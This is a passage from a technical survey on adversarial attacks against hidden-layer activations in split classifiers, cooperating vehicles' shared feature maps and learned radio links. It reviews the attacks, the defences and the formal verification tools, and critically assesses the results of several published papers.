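Some current work also changes activations at test time. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component that amplifies activations during training and attenuates them when the network is in use. Combined with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised a small residual network's accuracy against an ensemble of attacks by 4.99% and modestly lowered its clean accuracy. The evaluation includes AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks matter more for this method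 than for LAT, because the component stays in the network and an attacker can design an attack that accounts for it.

All of these methods sacrifice some accuracy on clean images. In Kumari and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.01% to 87.27%, and LAT recovered only about half a percentage point of that loss. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models from across the literature with ordinary ones and finds that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

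## Features sent between machines: split classifiers and cooperating vehicles

Some systems run one network on several machines and send a hidden layer's output from one to another. An attacker with access to the link or control of one of the machines can change those activations directly, whereas the training methods above perturb a hidden layer that no outsider can reach.

### Split computing

A large image classifier needs more computation than most phones can spare. Smaller networks designed for phones are usually less accurate, and sending every raw image to a server takes too much bandwidth. Split computing, introduced in the first section, is a compromise in which the phone sends the server a latent representation instead of the image. Designers often end the phone's part of the network with a bottleneck, a narrow layer that compresses the representation into fewer numbers. They choose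 the splitting point, the layer at which to cut the network, to balance the phone's workload against the amount of data it must send.

Zhang and colleagues consider a man in the middle, an attacker who intercepts the phone's messages on an insecure network and alters them without either side noticing. The attacker adds a latent perturbation within a budget ε so that the server picks the wrong class. The strongest attacker knows the weights of the back part and can follow its gradient. Weaker attackers see only the class scores, or only the winning class, and search by trial and error. All of them need a link without working authentication. If the phone and server share a secret key, the server can detect and discard altered messages.

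### The information-theoretic argument

Zhang and colleagues argue that a latent representation is harder to attack than an image, and that deeper splitting points and smaller latent vectors make it harder still. They measure robustness by mutual information, I(A;B), the amount that knowing A reveals about B. Processing an image X cannot add information about its correct label Y, so I(Y;Z), where Z is the latent representation, is at most I(Y;X). The server's answer can carry no more information about Y than Z does, so they use I(Y;Z) to measure robustness at that layer.

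They compare the two attacks at equal "information distortion", meaning the information about the label that is lost between image and latent representation. Let X′ be an attacked image, Z′ the latent representation it produces, and Z* a latent representation that the attacker changed directly. The distortions are

input attack: I(Y;X′) − I(Y;Z′)

latent attack: I(Y;X) − I(Y;Z*).

If these are equal, rearranging gives

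I(Y;Z*) − I(Y;Z′) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;X′).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the attacker makes X′ from X. The latent attack therefore leaves at least as much information about the label. Applying the same steps to two hidden layers, instead of an image and a hidden layer, gives the claim about depth.

The algebra is correct, but the definition of distortion already determines the result. Suppose a clean image carries 3 bits about its label and an input attack removes 1 bit from the image itself. The definition excludes that bit because it counts the input attack's losses only from X′ onward. At an equal distortion of 1 bit, the latent attack leaves 2 bits, while the input attack removes 2 bits in total and leaves 1. If both losses were counted from the clean image, equal distortion would leave equal information at either attack site. The theorem also doesn't specify how large a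 perturbation must be to cause a given distortion, which is what mainly matters to an attacker with a budget.

Mutual information also does not reliably indicate whether a fixed back part answers correctly. If an attack made the server classify every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, every answer would be wrong, even though the correct label could still be recovered perfectly from the latent representation.

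For the size of the latent vector, Zhang and colleagues give the formula

I(Y;Z_adv) = I*(Y;Z) − O(|Z||Y|/√n).

Here Z_adv is the attacked latent representation and I* is the ideal value for the architecture. |Z| and |Y| count the possible values of the latent representation and the label, and n is the number of examples. A smaller latent space shrinks the subtracted term, but making it too small lowers I*.

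That trade-off is plausible, but the formula only weakly supports it. The subtracted term comes from a bound on the error in estimating mutual information from n examples, and Zhang and colleagues assume that an attack pushes the result to this bound. The formula omits the budget ε, so it gives the same robustness for a tiny perturbation as for a huge one. The bound is also very loose. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and roughly 1.28 million training images, so even for a latent representation of a single 8-bit number, |Z||Y|/√n exceeds 200, while the label carries only about 10 bits.

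### Experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

To connect the theory with measurements, Zhang and colleagues applied five estimators of mutual information to the MNIST comparison from the first section, in which the latent attack did less damage than the input attack at the same ε. All five estimates fell as ε grew, and the latent attack generally left more information than the input attack. This trend fits the theory, but the values mean little, because the true mutual information cannot exceed about 3.3 bits with ten classes, yet one estimator never returned less than 5 and another never less than 8.

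In the much larger ImageNet experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly and measured how often each attack succeeded. They tested VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, each with and without a bottleneck, and usually attacked the output of the third of five blocks of layers. Four of the ten attacks used gradients, three used only class scores, and three used only the predicted class.

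On ResNet152 with a bottleneck and ε = 0.01, all ten attacks succeeded less often at the hidden layer than at the input, where the success rate was 57.49% higher on average. Three representative attacks, tested on all six architectures at ε = 0.003, also succeeded less often at the hidden layer in every case.

The effect of depth was large too. The table gives the success rates of PGD in per cent.

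| Network and budget | Input | First block | Third block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ε = 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| VGG16, ε = 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 |
| ResNet152, ε = 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet152, ε = 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 |

At the larger budget, only the last block still offers much protection, but cutting the network there defeats much of the purpose of splitting it, since the phone then runs nearly the whole network. At ε = 0.012, PGD succeeded on 99.0% of images both at ResNet152's input and after its first block, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that latent representations are always more robust than the input.

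Shrinking the latent vector protected against the attacks up to a point. A bottleneck with 12 channels (a channel is one grid of features) made the attacks less successful and lowered accuracy only slightly, from the original ResNet152's 78.31% to 77.47%. Reducing it further to 3 channels cut accuracy to 70.01% and made most attacks more successful, which matches the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues predicted.

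Before varying the number of channels, they compared six ways of compressing the message: three methods of training a bottleneck, JPEG compression, rounding to fewer bits (quantisation), and a bottleneck combined with data compression. Because some of these hide useful gradients from an attacker, they used only Square Attack and Triangle Attack, which don't need gradients. With a bottleneck, both attacks mostly failed at the hidden layer, even at ε = 0.05. With only JPEG or quantisation, Triangle Attack was nearly as successful there as at the input (a difference of 0.25%).

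The bottleneck results are less reassuring than they look, because the failure of Square Attack and Triangle Attack may reflect a poor search. Zhang and colleagues explain that both attacks search a restricted set of perturbations and have trouble finding effective ones in a compressed space. The gradient attacks and the score-based N-Attack are better evidence for the 12-channel bottleneck, since Zhang and colleagues chose them to compare channel numbers after the other two had failed.

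### How the budget can reverse the ranking

These experiments use the same ε at every layer, but the theorem assumes equal information distortion. As the first section showed, rescaling a layer changes the effect of a perturbation of size ε there without changing the classifier. In the l2 attacks, the length of the allowed perturbation also depends on the number of entries, because Zhang and colleagues fix the mean squared change per entry. A vector with a quarter as many entries gets a perturbation half as long, which may explain part of the benefit of a smaller latent vector.

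Kumari and colleagues based their latent budgets on the displacement caused by input attacks, and found nearly the opposite, that latent attacks did more damage than input attacks. A one-dimensional example shows how the choice of budget can change the comparison. Suppose the front part computes z = g(x) = 20x, and the decision flips when z falls by 1. An input attack needs a change of 0.05 and a latent attack needs a change of 1, so at equal ε the hidden layer looks twenty times as robust. But an input change of 0.05 displaces z by exactly 1, so if the latent budget follows that displacement, both attacks start to succeed at the same point.

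With more than one activation, such a budget also allows displacements that no input could cause, as the previous section showed, so the latent attack can do even more harm than the input attack. The budgets alone are enough to reverse a ranking, but they may not explain the whole disagreement. The networks also differed, since Kumari and colleagues tested ones already trained against input attacks.

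Neither budget really limits a man in the middle on a digital link, because an attacker who can alter the message can also replace it completely, for instance with the latent representation of a different photograph. The server would then receive an ordinary vector and return the wrong answer with high confidence. A small ε matters only if the server checks incoming messages and the attacker wants to pass the check. Transmission power does set a physical limit on the radio links with learned encoders discussed in the next section.

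### Vehicles that share feature maps

A car's own sensors cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, but another car's sensors might. In collaborative perception, vehicles and roadside units share what they sense. They could send raw sensor data, which takes a lot of bandwidth, or finished detections, which leave out detail. As a compromise, most current systems send a feature map, which is a grid of activations laid out as if seen from above. The receiving vehicle aligns the incoming maps with its own position, fuses them with its own map, and runs a detector that draws a box around each object.

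The back part h now includes the fusion and the detector, and it has several inputs. If z0 is the receiver's own feature map and z1 is the attacker's, the attack is

maximise L(h(z0, z1 + d, z2, …, zn)) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker may choose a loss L that rewards hiding real objects, creating false ones, or causing detection errors of any kind. The perturbation enters through only one vehicle's message, and fusing it with messages from the honest vehicles can weaken its effect. For example, if the receiver averages the maps of five vehicles, a single attacker's perturbation d shrinks to d/5.

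Authentication helps much less between cooperating vehicles than in split computing, because the attacker can be a legitimate participant whose software is compromised. If all vehicles run the same model, this attacker also has a copy of the weights. But vehicles typically exchange feature maps at least ten times a second, which leaves the attacker at most 100 milliseconds to compute a perturbation for each frame.

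### A budget scaled to the receiver's features

Early studies of these attacks used absolute budgets. In *MADE*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023) set budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 per activation on one dataset and 1.0 to 2.0 on another, where they used a different detector. The smallest budget on the second dataset was therefore five times the largest on the first.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, tie the budget to the feature map of the receiver instead. Their rule for each entry i is

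|d_i| ≤ ε · max(|z0_i|, mean of |z0| over all entries).

Suppose a receiver's map has the four entries (4, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 1, so at ε = 1 the attacker may change the first entry by 4 and each of the others by 1. If all features grow tenfold, the allowed changes do too, so one value of ε means roughly the same thing for different encoders. If only one channel is rescaled, its allowed changes do not fully scale with it, because the allowance for zero entries depends on the mean of the whole map. Zero entries make up 79% to 91% of the maps that Wang and colleagues examined.

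ε = 1 is also a large budget, since it lets an active entry change by as much as the receiver's own value. For that reason Wang and colleagues report the effect of random noise of the same size. Their table below gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. A detected box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area the two boxes cover together, is at least 0.5. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU). The vehicles in the test carry different sensors and encoders, and the five designs translate one vehicle's features for another in different ways.

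| Design | No attack | Random noise | PGD, 500 steps | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL (aligned encoders) | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| STAMP (adapter networks) | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.136 | 0.063 |
| CodeFilling (entries from a fixed codebook) | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GenComm (receiver regenerates the map with a diffusion model) | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.369 | 0.768 |
| UniTrans (transformer) | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.062 | 0.128 |

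Wang and colleagues train the generator, a neural network, in advance on a copy of the perception system. It then produces a perturbation in about 2 milliseconds without knowing where the real objects are. The PGD attack needs their locations and takes 2.3 to 28.6 seconds per frame, far too long for a moving car.

A single pass of the generator beats 500 steps of PGD on the first three designs, even though PGD optimizes its perturbation on the frame under attack. On those designs, the gradient of the loss is zero on more than 99% of the message's entries, because each grid cell's prediction depends only on the features at that cell. PGD suppresses the cells that the loss counts, but neighbouring cells still detect the object, whereas the generator perturbs the whole neighbourhood. Restricting the generator's perturbation to entries with a nonzero gradient weakened the attack on HEAL, raising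 average precision from 0.201 to 0.326.

This result suggests that earlier measurements may have overstated robustness. PGD with the field's usual step size left HEAL at 0.822, so it did less harm than random noise. CodeFilling, which replaces each feature with an entry from a fixed codebook, looked almost immune to PGD even at larger budgets, but the generator did more damage. For reference, Wang and colleagues also let an attack change the codebook entries with no limit on the size of the changes. That attack reached 0.686, which they treat as close to the most damage an attacker can do through this channel. But their generator reached 0.646 at ε = 1.5, so 0.686 can't be a true limit.

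The attack also worked on recordings from real vehicles and roadside units, where the generator lowered HEAL's average precision from 0.744 to 0.290 with laser sensors on both sides. Deleting the attacker's message changed average precision by at most 0.011, so the harm came from the perturbation and not from the loss of useful data. In the simulated tests, the attack on HEAL and STAMP erased 39% and 51% of the objects that only the receiver's own sensor could see, so a car that accepts such a message can detect fewer objects than it would alone.

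### Comparing and excluding messages

Most defences look for a vehicle whose message disagrees with the others. An early defence, ROBOSAC, fuses random subsets of the messages until it finds one whose detections agree with the receiver's own.

MADE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, checks each sender separately. It runs the detector on the receiver's own map, then again with one other vehicle's map added, and measures how much the boxes and their confidence scores change. A second test passes the change in the fused features through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. The autoencoder is trained on changes caused by benign messages, so a change it reproduces badly is suspicious.

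MADE turns each measurement into a p-value by comparing it with measurements from honest vehicles. With 1,000 honest examples, a measurement more extreme than all of them gets a p-value of 1/1001. At the usual 5% level, MADE removes a vehicle if one of its p-values is at most 0.025 or both are at most 0.05. Its average precision was within 1.27% of that of a defender who knows which vehicles are malicious on a simulated dataset, and within 0.28% on a real one.

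*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids running the detector repeatedly. It subtracts the incoming feature map from the receiver's own and uses a trained classifier to classify whether the difference looks malicious. The table gives the percentage of malicious messages it caught. In the last column, the classifier's training data did not include the attack being tested.

| Attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.10, attack not in training |
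|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100.00 | 98.97 | 94.48 |
| BIM (PGD without a random start) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| C&W (seeks the smallest successful change) | 100.00 | 98.96 | 85.76 |
| FGSM (one step) | 94.24 | 56.80 | 28.57 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.88 | 55.63 | 59.04 |

The false alarm rate was below 1% in every case in the table. The classifier was weakest against small perturbations of an unfamiliar kind, missing more than 70% of malicious messages for FGSM at the lower budget. Hu and colleagues also report results for unfamiliar attacks at a budget of 0.25, but the figures for the individual attacks are hard to rely on because they are identical to those with full training and don't match the reported average.

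In driving tests with one attacker and a budget of 0.25, average precision fell from 0.80 to 0.25 without a defence. CP-Guard+ raised it to 0.72, compared with 0.65 for MADE and 0.62 for ROBOSAC. With two attackers and a budget of 0.5, CP-Guard+ was barely ahead of MADE, and both scored about 0.63.

All these methods rely on the receiver's own features being correct, but an attacker can corrupt those too by firing laser pulses at the car's sensor. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each frame with the one before. They found that detections that had not been attacked had a similarity of about 0.8 between consecutive frames, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacked ones rarely exceeded 0.3.

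Their defence, PRBI, splits the vehicles into two groups and checks each group's joint detections against the last good frame. In a purely random split, a given group has about a 1/2^k chance of containing none of the k attackers, so if a share η of the checks succeeds, the number of attackers is about log2(1/η). With two attackers among five vehicles, Yu and colleagues observed η = 0.258, which gives an estimate of 1.95 attackers.

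PRBI then puts the most suspicious vehicles together in one group and updates its estimates. It needed an average of 2.5 extra detector runs per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC, and recovered 79.4% to 86.9% of the average precision lost to three standard attacks.

### Attackers who expect a defence

Hu and colleagues state that they did not consider attackers who optimise their perturbation to evade the detector. Such an attacker could maximise L − λD, where D is the detector's estimate that a message is malicious and λ sets how much stealth matters. CP-Guard+ is a neural network, so an attacker with a copy of it can use its gradient. The detector compares each message with the receiver's feature map, which the receiver also broadcasts to the other vehicles.

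Wang and colleagues provide some evidence of what this could achieve. While training their generator, they also trained a second network to tell perturbed features from unperturbed ones, and rewarded the generator for fooling it. They tested the result on STAMP against LUCIA, a defence that gives less weight to vehicles with unusual features. The attack removed 32.5% of objects with this reward, compared with 2.0% without it. The reward did not target LUCIA specifically, so an attack designed around that defence might do better.

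An attacker can also escape notice by making a small change where it matters most. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that makes a real car appear slightly out of place, rather than removing it or inventing a new one. The attacker computes the features that the car would produce at the false position, amplifies them to outweigh those from honest vehicles, and adds a learned correction. In tests on three detectors with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, 75% to 94% of attempts produced a box that matched the false position with an IoU above 0.5.

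For the driving scenarios, the attacker keeps the false position within 0.5 metres of the true one, which limits the change in the detector's output instead of the size of d. Repeated over several frames, these shifts can make a car in the next lane appear to be moving in, causing the victim to brake. This happened in 9 of 12 simulated cases. Making an approaching car appear farther away raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 cases. The samples are small, but they suggest that a drop in average precision is a poor measure of danger.

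Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. The attack alters only about 50 of the roughly 140,000 grid cells in a feature map, so any measure of distance over the whole map barely changes. LUCIA's trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence that compares the vehicles' features only around objects that could affect the car's driving and on which the fused detection and the receiver's own detection disagree. It caught 58% to 84% of the attacks while raising false alarms in 5% of honest cases. An attacker can respond by amplifying the false features less, though this also makes the shift less reliable.

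Every defence that uses the receiver's own view as its reference has a more basic problem. Vehicles share features to report what the receiver cannot see, so even an accurate report of a hidden pedestrian disagrees with the receiver's view. A strict check discards such reports, but loosening it lets an attacker erase or invent objects in the same blind spots.

### What the defences prove

None of the four defences (MADE, CP-Guard+, PRBI and the object-level defence) has been proven to keep detections correct under every perturbation within a budget, although two of them have a statistical or mathematical guarantee of another kind.

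MADE wrongly flags honest vehicles at no more than a chosen rate, provided that honest messages on the road resemble the honest examples used for calibration and the two tests satisfy standard statistical conditions. It doesn't guarantee a limit on missed attacks, because the calibration uses no attacks.

Yu and colleagues prove that PRBI's estimate m of the number of attackers converges to the true number k. Feedback can explain why. While m is below k, the suspect group is too small to hold all the attackers, so both groups fail the test and m rises. Once m reaches k, the remaining vehicles pass and m falls again. The argument holds only if every group with an attacker fails the test and the first frame is correct.

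An attack that shifts cars by half a metre could break the assumption that groups with an attacker fail. PRBI counts how many boxes match between frames. If the box around a 1.8-metre-wide car moves 0.5 metres sideways, it still overlaps the true box with an IoU of about 0.57, which counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5. Zhang, Zhang and Mao did not include PRBI among the five defences they tested, so it is unknown whether PRBI would detect the attack.

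A proof of correct detection would first need a limit on how much the attacker can change the activations. The receiver could enforce one by clipping every incoming activation to a fixed range, say 0 to 1. If it then averages the maps of five vehicles, one attacker can move each fused activation by at most 0.2, and a verifier could treat the detector as an ordinary network whose input varies by up to that amount. The proof would have to cover simultaneous changes to all activations, and each map in the experiments of Hu and colleagues has 262,144.

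## Learned radio links verified against noise produced by a neural network

In a conventional radio link, the transmitter compresses the message, adds redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors, and sends the result as a signal. The receiver tries to recover every bit, whatever the message means. Semantic communication replaces most of these steps with neural networks and delivers only what the receiver needs for its task. For example, an encoder network might turn a picture of a traffic light into a short list of numbers, which the transmitter sends as signal values. A decoder network at the receiver then rebuilds enough of the picture to tell red from green.

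The encoder is the front part of a network and the decoder is the back part, so anything the channel adds to the encoder's output is a latent perturbation. The threat is realistic because anyone with a suitable transmitter can interfere. Unlike the man in the middle in the previous section, a jammer can only add to the signal, and its transmitter's power limits how much.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, try to prove that noise produced by a neural network cannot change the receiver's decision. Their tool, VSCAN, checks a system made up of an encoder E, a decoder D and a classifier F that labels the decoded image. The classifier is trained first, on the original images, and the encoder and decoder are then trained to send the information required for classification.

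### A jammer that cannot see the message

PGD computes a perturbation for one known input. A jammer doesn't know what the transmitter will send next, so its noise has to work on many messages. Le and colleagues assume that the attacker trains a generator network G in advance. The generator takes a random vector r, called the trigger, with entries between −1 and 1, and outputs a noise vector n = G(r).

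Training rewards the generator for raising the classifier's loss over many messages. It also penalises any noise entry whose square exceeds a limit ρ, because an energy monitor at the receiver would detect strong noise. A second network learns to distinguish the generator's output from Gaussian noise, and the generator learns to produce noise that this network misclassifies as Gaussian. The attacker knows the weights of every network in the link.

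Only the power limit appears as a constraint in the proof. The resemblance to Gaussian noise is trained into the generator's weights, which stay fixed during verification. Le and colleagues express the limit in decibels relative to the average signal power. The noise in each entry can reach a tenth of that power at −10 dB, about a third at −5 dB, and the full amount at 0 dB.

### From the generator to a set of noise vectors

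A norm ball lets every entry of the perturbation vary freely, but the entries of a generator's output are related because they all come from the same trigger. One can therefore place the generator before the network under test, let the trigger vary, and verify the network over a set of perturbations that may be much smaller than the ball.

The small network from the first section shows the difference. Its latent representation at x = 1 is (1, 1) and its margin is z1 + z2 − 1. Suppose the jammer's generator has a single trigger r and a single ReLU:

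n = (1.2·ReLU(r) − 0.4, 0.4 − 1.2·ReLU(r)).

The two entries cancel for every trigger, so the margin stays at 1. A power limit of ρ = 0.49 lets each entry range from −0.7 to 0.7. The l∞ ball of radius 0.7 also contains (−0.7, −0.7), which lowers the margin to −0.4.

VSCAN describes the generator with the mixed-integer encoding from the first section. If y stands for ReLU(r) and a is its binary variable, the constraints here are

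y ≥ 0, y ≥ r, y ≤ a, y ≤ r + 1 − a.

The power limit adds the constraints n1² ≤ 0.49 and n2² ≤ 0.49. An optimiser then finds the lowest and highest values of each noise entry separately. In the example, n1 ranges from −0.4 to 0.7 and n2 from −0.7 to 0.4.

Le and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi for this step because the squares make the constraints quadratic, and standard network verifiers can't handle those directly. But each constraint involves only one entry, so n1² ≤ 0.49 can be written as −0.7 ≤ n1 ≤ 0.7, which is linear. The limit also excludes some outputs that the generator can produce. At r = 1, the generator in the example produces (0.8, −0.8), which exceeds the limit, so the program discards it. A trained generator can also exceed the limit, because training penalises excess power but doesn't prevent it, and the proof doesn't cover that noise.

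The decoder receives only the intervals, so the relation between the entries is lost:

| Noise that may reach the back part | Lowest margin |
|---|---|
| Generator outputs within the power limit | 1 |
| The box around those outputs | −0.1 |
| Every vector within the power limit | −0.4 |

The box contains (−0.4, −0.7), which no trigger produces. The first section described the same error for boxes around reachable activations. A proof on the box is valid for the generator, because the box contains every output within the power limit. But a failure may occur only at points that no trigger produces, so VSCAN searches for a trigger that causes the failure through the actual generator.

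Le and colleagues call their approach sound and complete, which is true for the box. For the generator it is only sound, because a property can hold for every trigger and still fail somewhere in the box. A verifier could keep the relation between the entries by treating the generator, decoder and classifier as one network. The power limit could be part of the generator, since clipping a number to a fixed range takes two ReLUs. VSCAN builds such a combined network only to check counterexamples.

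### The property and what it leaves out

For an image x, VSCAN tries to prove that

F(D(E(x, s) + n + e)) = F(x)

for every blur strength s in a given range, every n in the box and every e within the range of ordinary channel noise. The property thus combines an input perturbation with a latent one. It requires the classifier to give the same label after transmission as for the clean original, even if that label is wrong. Blurring adds only one variable, whereas free changes to the pixels would add 784 or 3,072.

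Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so Le and colleagues cut it off at three standard deviations. The noise on a single entry of the latent vector stays within that range 99.7% of the time. It stays within range on all 16 entries of a short vector about 96% of the time, but on all 64 entries of a longer one only about 84% of the time, so the proof does not cover roughly one in six ordinary transmissions with the longer vector.

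The way Le and colleagues handle the trigger is a larger restriction. They divide its range into ten intervals, such as −1 to −0.8, and verify each one separately. In their notation, every entry of the trigger r lies in the same interval. A real jammer draws each entry independently, so a typical trigger mixes entries from different intervals. With 16 entries, the ten cases cover only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the possible triggers. Noise from the other triggers may still fall inside a box that VSCAN has checked, but this is not guaranteed. For CIFAR-10 the intervals are even narrower, for example −0.91 to −0.89.

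### How much VSCAN proved

The main experiment has 600 cases, which combine ten images each from CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) with ten trigger intervals and three power limits (−10, −7.5 and −5 dB). The networks are small, with about 160,000 parameters in total, and the generator has three layers. The classifiers reach 79.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 88.37% on FashionMNIST.

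VSCAN proved 263 cases (44%) and refuted 291 (49%). The median time per case was about 10 seconds with α,β-CROWN and 12 seconds with NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the 2025 competition, on a machine with one A100 graphics processor. Of the refuted cases, 232 were from CIFAR-10 and 59 were from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. That leaves at most 68 CIFAR-10 cases that could have been proved, so at least 195 of the 263 proofs are for FashionMNIST.

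A refutation means that some trigger makes the receiver mislabel one particular image, not that a jammer is likely to produce that trigger. When Le and colleagues drew triggers at random, they found failures in 228 of the CIFAR-10 cases on average, almost as many as VSCAN found, but in only 13 of the FashionMNIST cases. Harmful triggers seem to be common for the CIFAR-10 link and rare for the FashionMNIST link.

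Further experiments varied the power limit and the length of the latent vector, with 300 cases per setting. The table gives the results with NeuralSAT, which proved more cases than α,β-CROWN in most settings.

| Setting | Refuted | Proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power limit −5 dB | 66 | 81 | 153 |
| Power limit 0 dB | 103 | 48 | 149 |
| Power limit 5 dB | 125 | 35 | 140 |
| 16 latent numbers | 105 | 150 | 45 |
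| 32 latent numbers | 95 | 13 | 192 |
| 64 latent numbers | 94 | 1 | 205 |

In Le and colleagues' results, time-outs fall from 153 to 140 as the power limit is loosened, although they write that looser limits lead to more time-outs. The number falls because attacks refute more of the cases. Among the cases that no attack refuted, the share proved drops from 35% to 20%, so proofs do get harder.

They also conclude that long latent vectors are more vulnerable and recommend short ones. The table doesn't support the first claim. Attacks succeeded slightly less often with 64 numbers than with 16, and nearly all the remaining cases timed out, so we don't know whether they are safe. A short vector does improve the chance of a proof, probably because each additional entry gives the verifier another interval to combine with the rest. An operator who needs a certificate therefore still has a good reason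 to prefer a short vector.

### Perturbation networks for effects with a known formula

VSCAN keeps the structure of the blur but not of the noise. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2025) shows in an experiment on input perturbations how much losing such structure can matter. It introduces VeriS, which builds a small network for a known effect, such as an echo or a motion blur, and places it before the classifier. This network's only input is the strength of the effect, between 0 and 1, and the original recording or picture is encoded in its fixed weights. An echo raises or lowers thousands of samples together, and separate intervals around each sample would lose that relation.

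VeriS makes these combined networks easier to verify by merging layers and by writing absolute values as |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). On networks for speech commands, heart recordings and images, it settled 4,289 of 5,508 problems (78%), either by proving the property or by finding a real counterexample. It settled 94% of the problems with filters and blurs, but only 49% of those with time warping, where the added network brings the total to as many as 48 million neurons.

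On the 3,564 filter and blur problems, the paper compares VeriS with a version that replaces each perturbed set by intervals:

| Description of the perturbed inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals around each value | 0 | 3,546 | 18 |
| Perturbation network | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |

All 3,546 counterexamples in the first row are spurious because they break the relation between the values. The paper acknowledges that tighter intervals might exist, but the gap is so large that they would be unlikely to reverse the result.

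Because the strength is the only input variable, splitting its range is a practical way to search. α,β-CROWN solved 77% to 95% of the problems this way, depending on the filter, but only 20% to 70% when it split on individual neurons.

### Refining the proof when a generator describes the change

Other changes have no convenient formula, such as the effect of snow on a picture of a street sign. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, learned them from data. Their generator takes an image x and a latent code, and outputs a changed version of the image. The set to verify is

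{ G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where the networks μ and σ give the typical code for x and its spread. The budget δ therefore counts roughly in standard deviations. Wu and colleagues join the generator to the classifier and treat z as the input of the combined network. No attacker has access to this code. Perturbing it is a way to describe changes in the image.

The combined network is hard to verify because the generator's last layer uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. A verifier can represent a ReLU exactly by splitting it into linear cases, but a sigmoid is curved, so straight lines can only bound it from above and below. If the verifier never adjusts its initial lines, splitting the ReLUs cannot close the gap between those lines and the curve. An MNIST generator has 784 sigmoids, one per pixel, so computing tight bounds for all of them at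 the start would be slow.

Abstraction refinement tightens the linear bounds only where a failed proof shows this is necessary. The verifier first tries to prove the property with loose bounds. If it succeeds, the property holds for the real network, because the bounds contain everything that network can do. Otherwise the verifier returns a counterexample with a value for every neuron, and the procedure checks whether each sigmoid's output is correct for its input. If they all are, the counterexample is real. Otherwise the procedure adds bounds that exclude this counterexample and tries again.

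Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −2 and 2, and the counterexample pairs the input 0 with the output 0.6. The true output is 0.5. The procedure can add an upper bound with a bend at that point:

output ≤ 0.5 + 0.19t for t ≤ 0, and output ≤ 0.5 + 0.25t for t > 0.

This bound lies above the sigmoid over the whole range, so it excludes none of its actual values, but it rules out an output of 0.6 at input 0. Each bend adds another pair of cases for the verifier to check, so Wu and colleagues add at most 30 such bounds in the first round and double the maximum in each later round.

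They tested the method on MNIST digits that the generator slanted sideways. For each of 100 test images, they raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed or ran out of its 20 minutes. For one pair of generator and classifier, the averages were:

| Method | Largest certified δ | Seconds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds only | 0.104 | not reported |
| Branch and bound with fixed sigmoid bounds | 0.139 | 7.8 |
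| Abstraction refinement | 0.157 | 84.1 |

Refinement certified a 13% larger perturbation than branch and bound but took about eleven times as long. It needed only 1.5 rounds on average. As with other latent budgets, the values of δ are hard to compare between generators, because the same change in the code can alter the picture by different amounts.

### What a generator leaves uncovered

A proof of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce. If the training data contained only light snow, the proof may not apply to a blizzard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a counterexample includes a picture, which people can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof provides no such picture. They also cite a theorem that a well-trained generator comes close to the real shifted image with high probability, but a real image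 can be close to a generated one and still fall outside the set that the proof covers.

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, point out that verifying a classifier over a set of generated images may wrongly suggest that it ignores some attribute, when in fact the generator never learned to draw that attribute and the images don't vary in it. Their method avoids passing the set through an image generator by attaching an invertible layer to the classifier's intermediate features and defining the perturbation in that layer's output. The verifier then has to process only the inverse of the layer and the rest of the classifier. This takes less computation and starts from the features of the original image, but the set can still omit some of the intended changes.

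This limitation matters more for a radio link than for weather, because a jammer can respond to a proof by training a different generator. VSCAN's box helps here, since the proof covers any noise inside the box, however the jammer produced it. Covering every jammer within the power limit would require verifying the whole range from −√ρ to √ρ in each entry, which is harder.

### Measured robustness compared with classical links

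Despite VSCAN's many refutations, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* that learned links can be more robust than classical ones. They measured the least attack power needed to degrade a received CIFAR-10 image to a fixed low quality, a mean squared pixel error of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both links used the same transmission power and sent 768 signal values per image. Their attacker is stronger than VSCAN's because it sees each received signal before choosing the perturbation.

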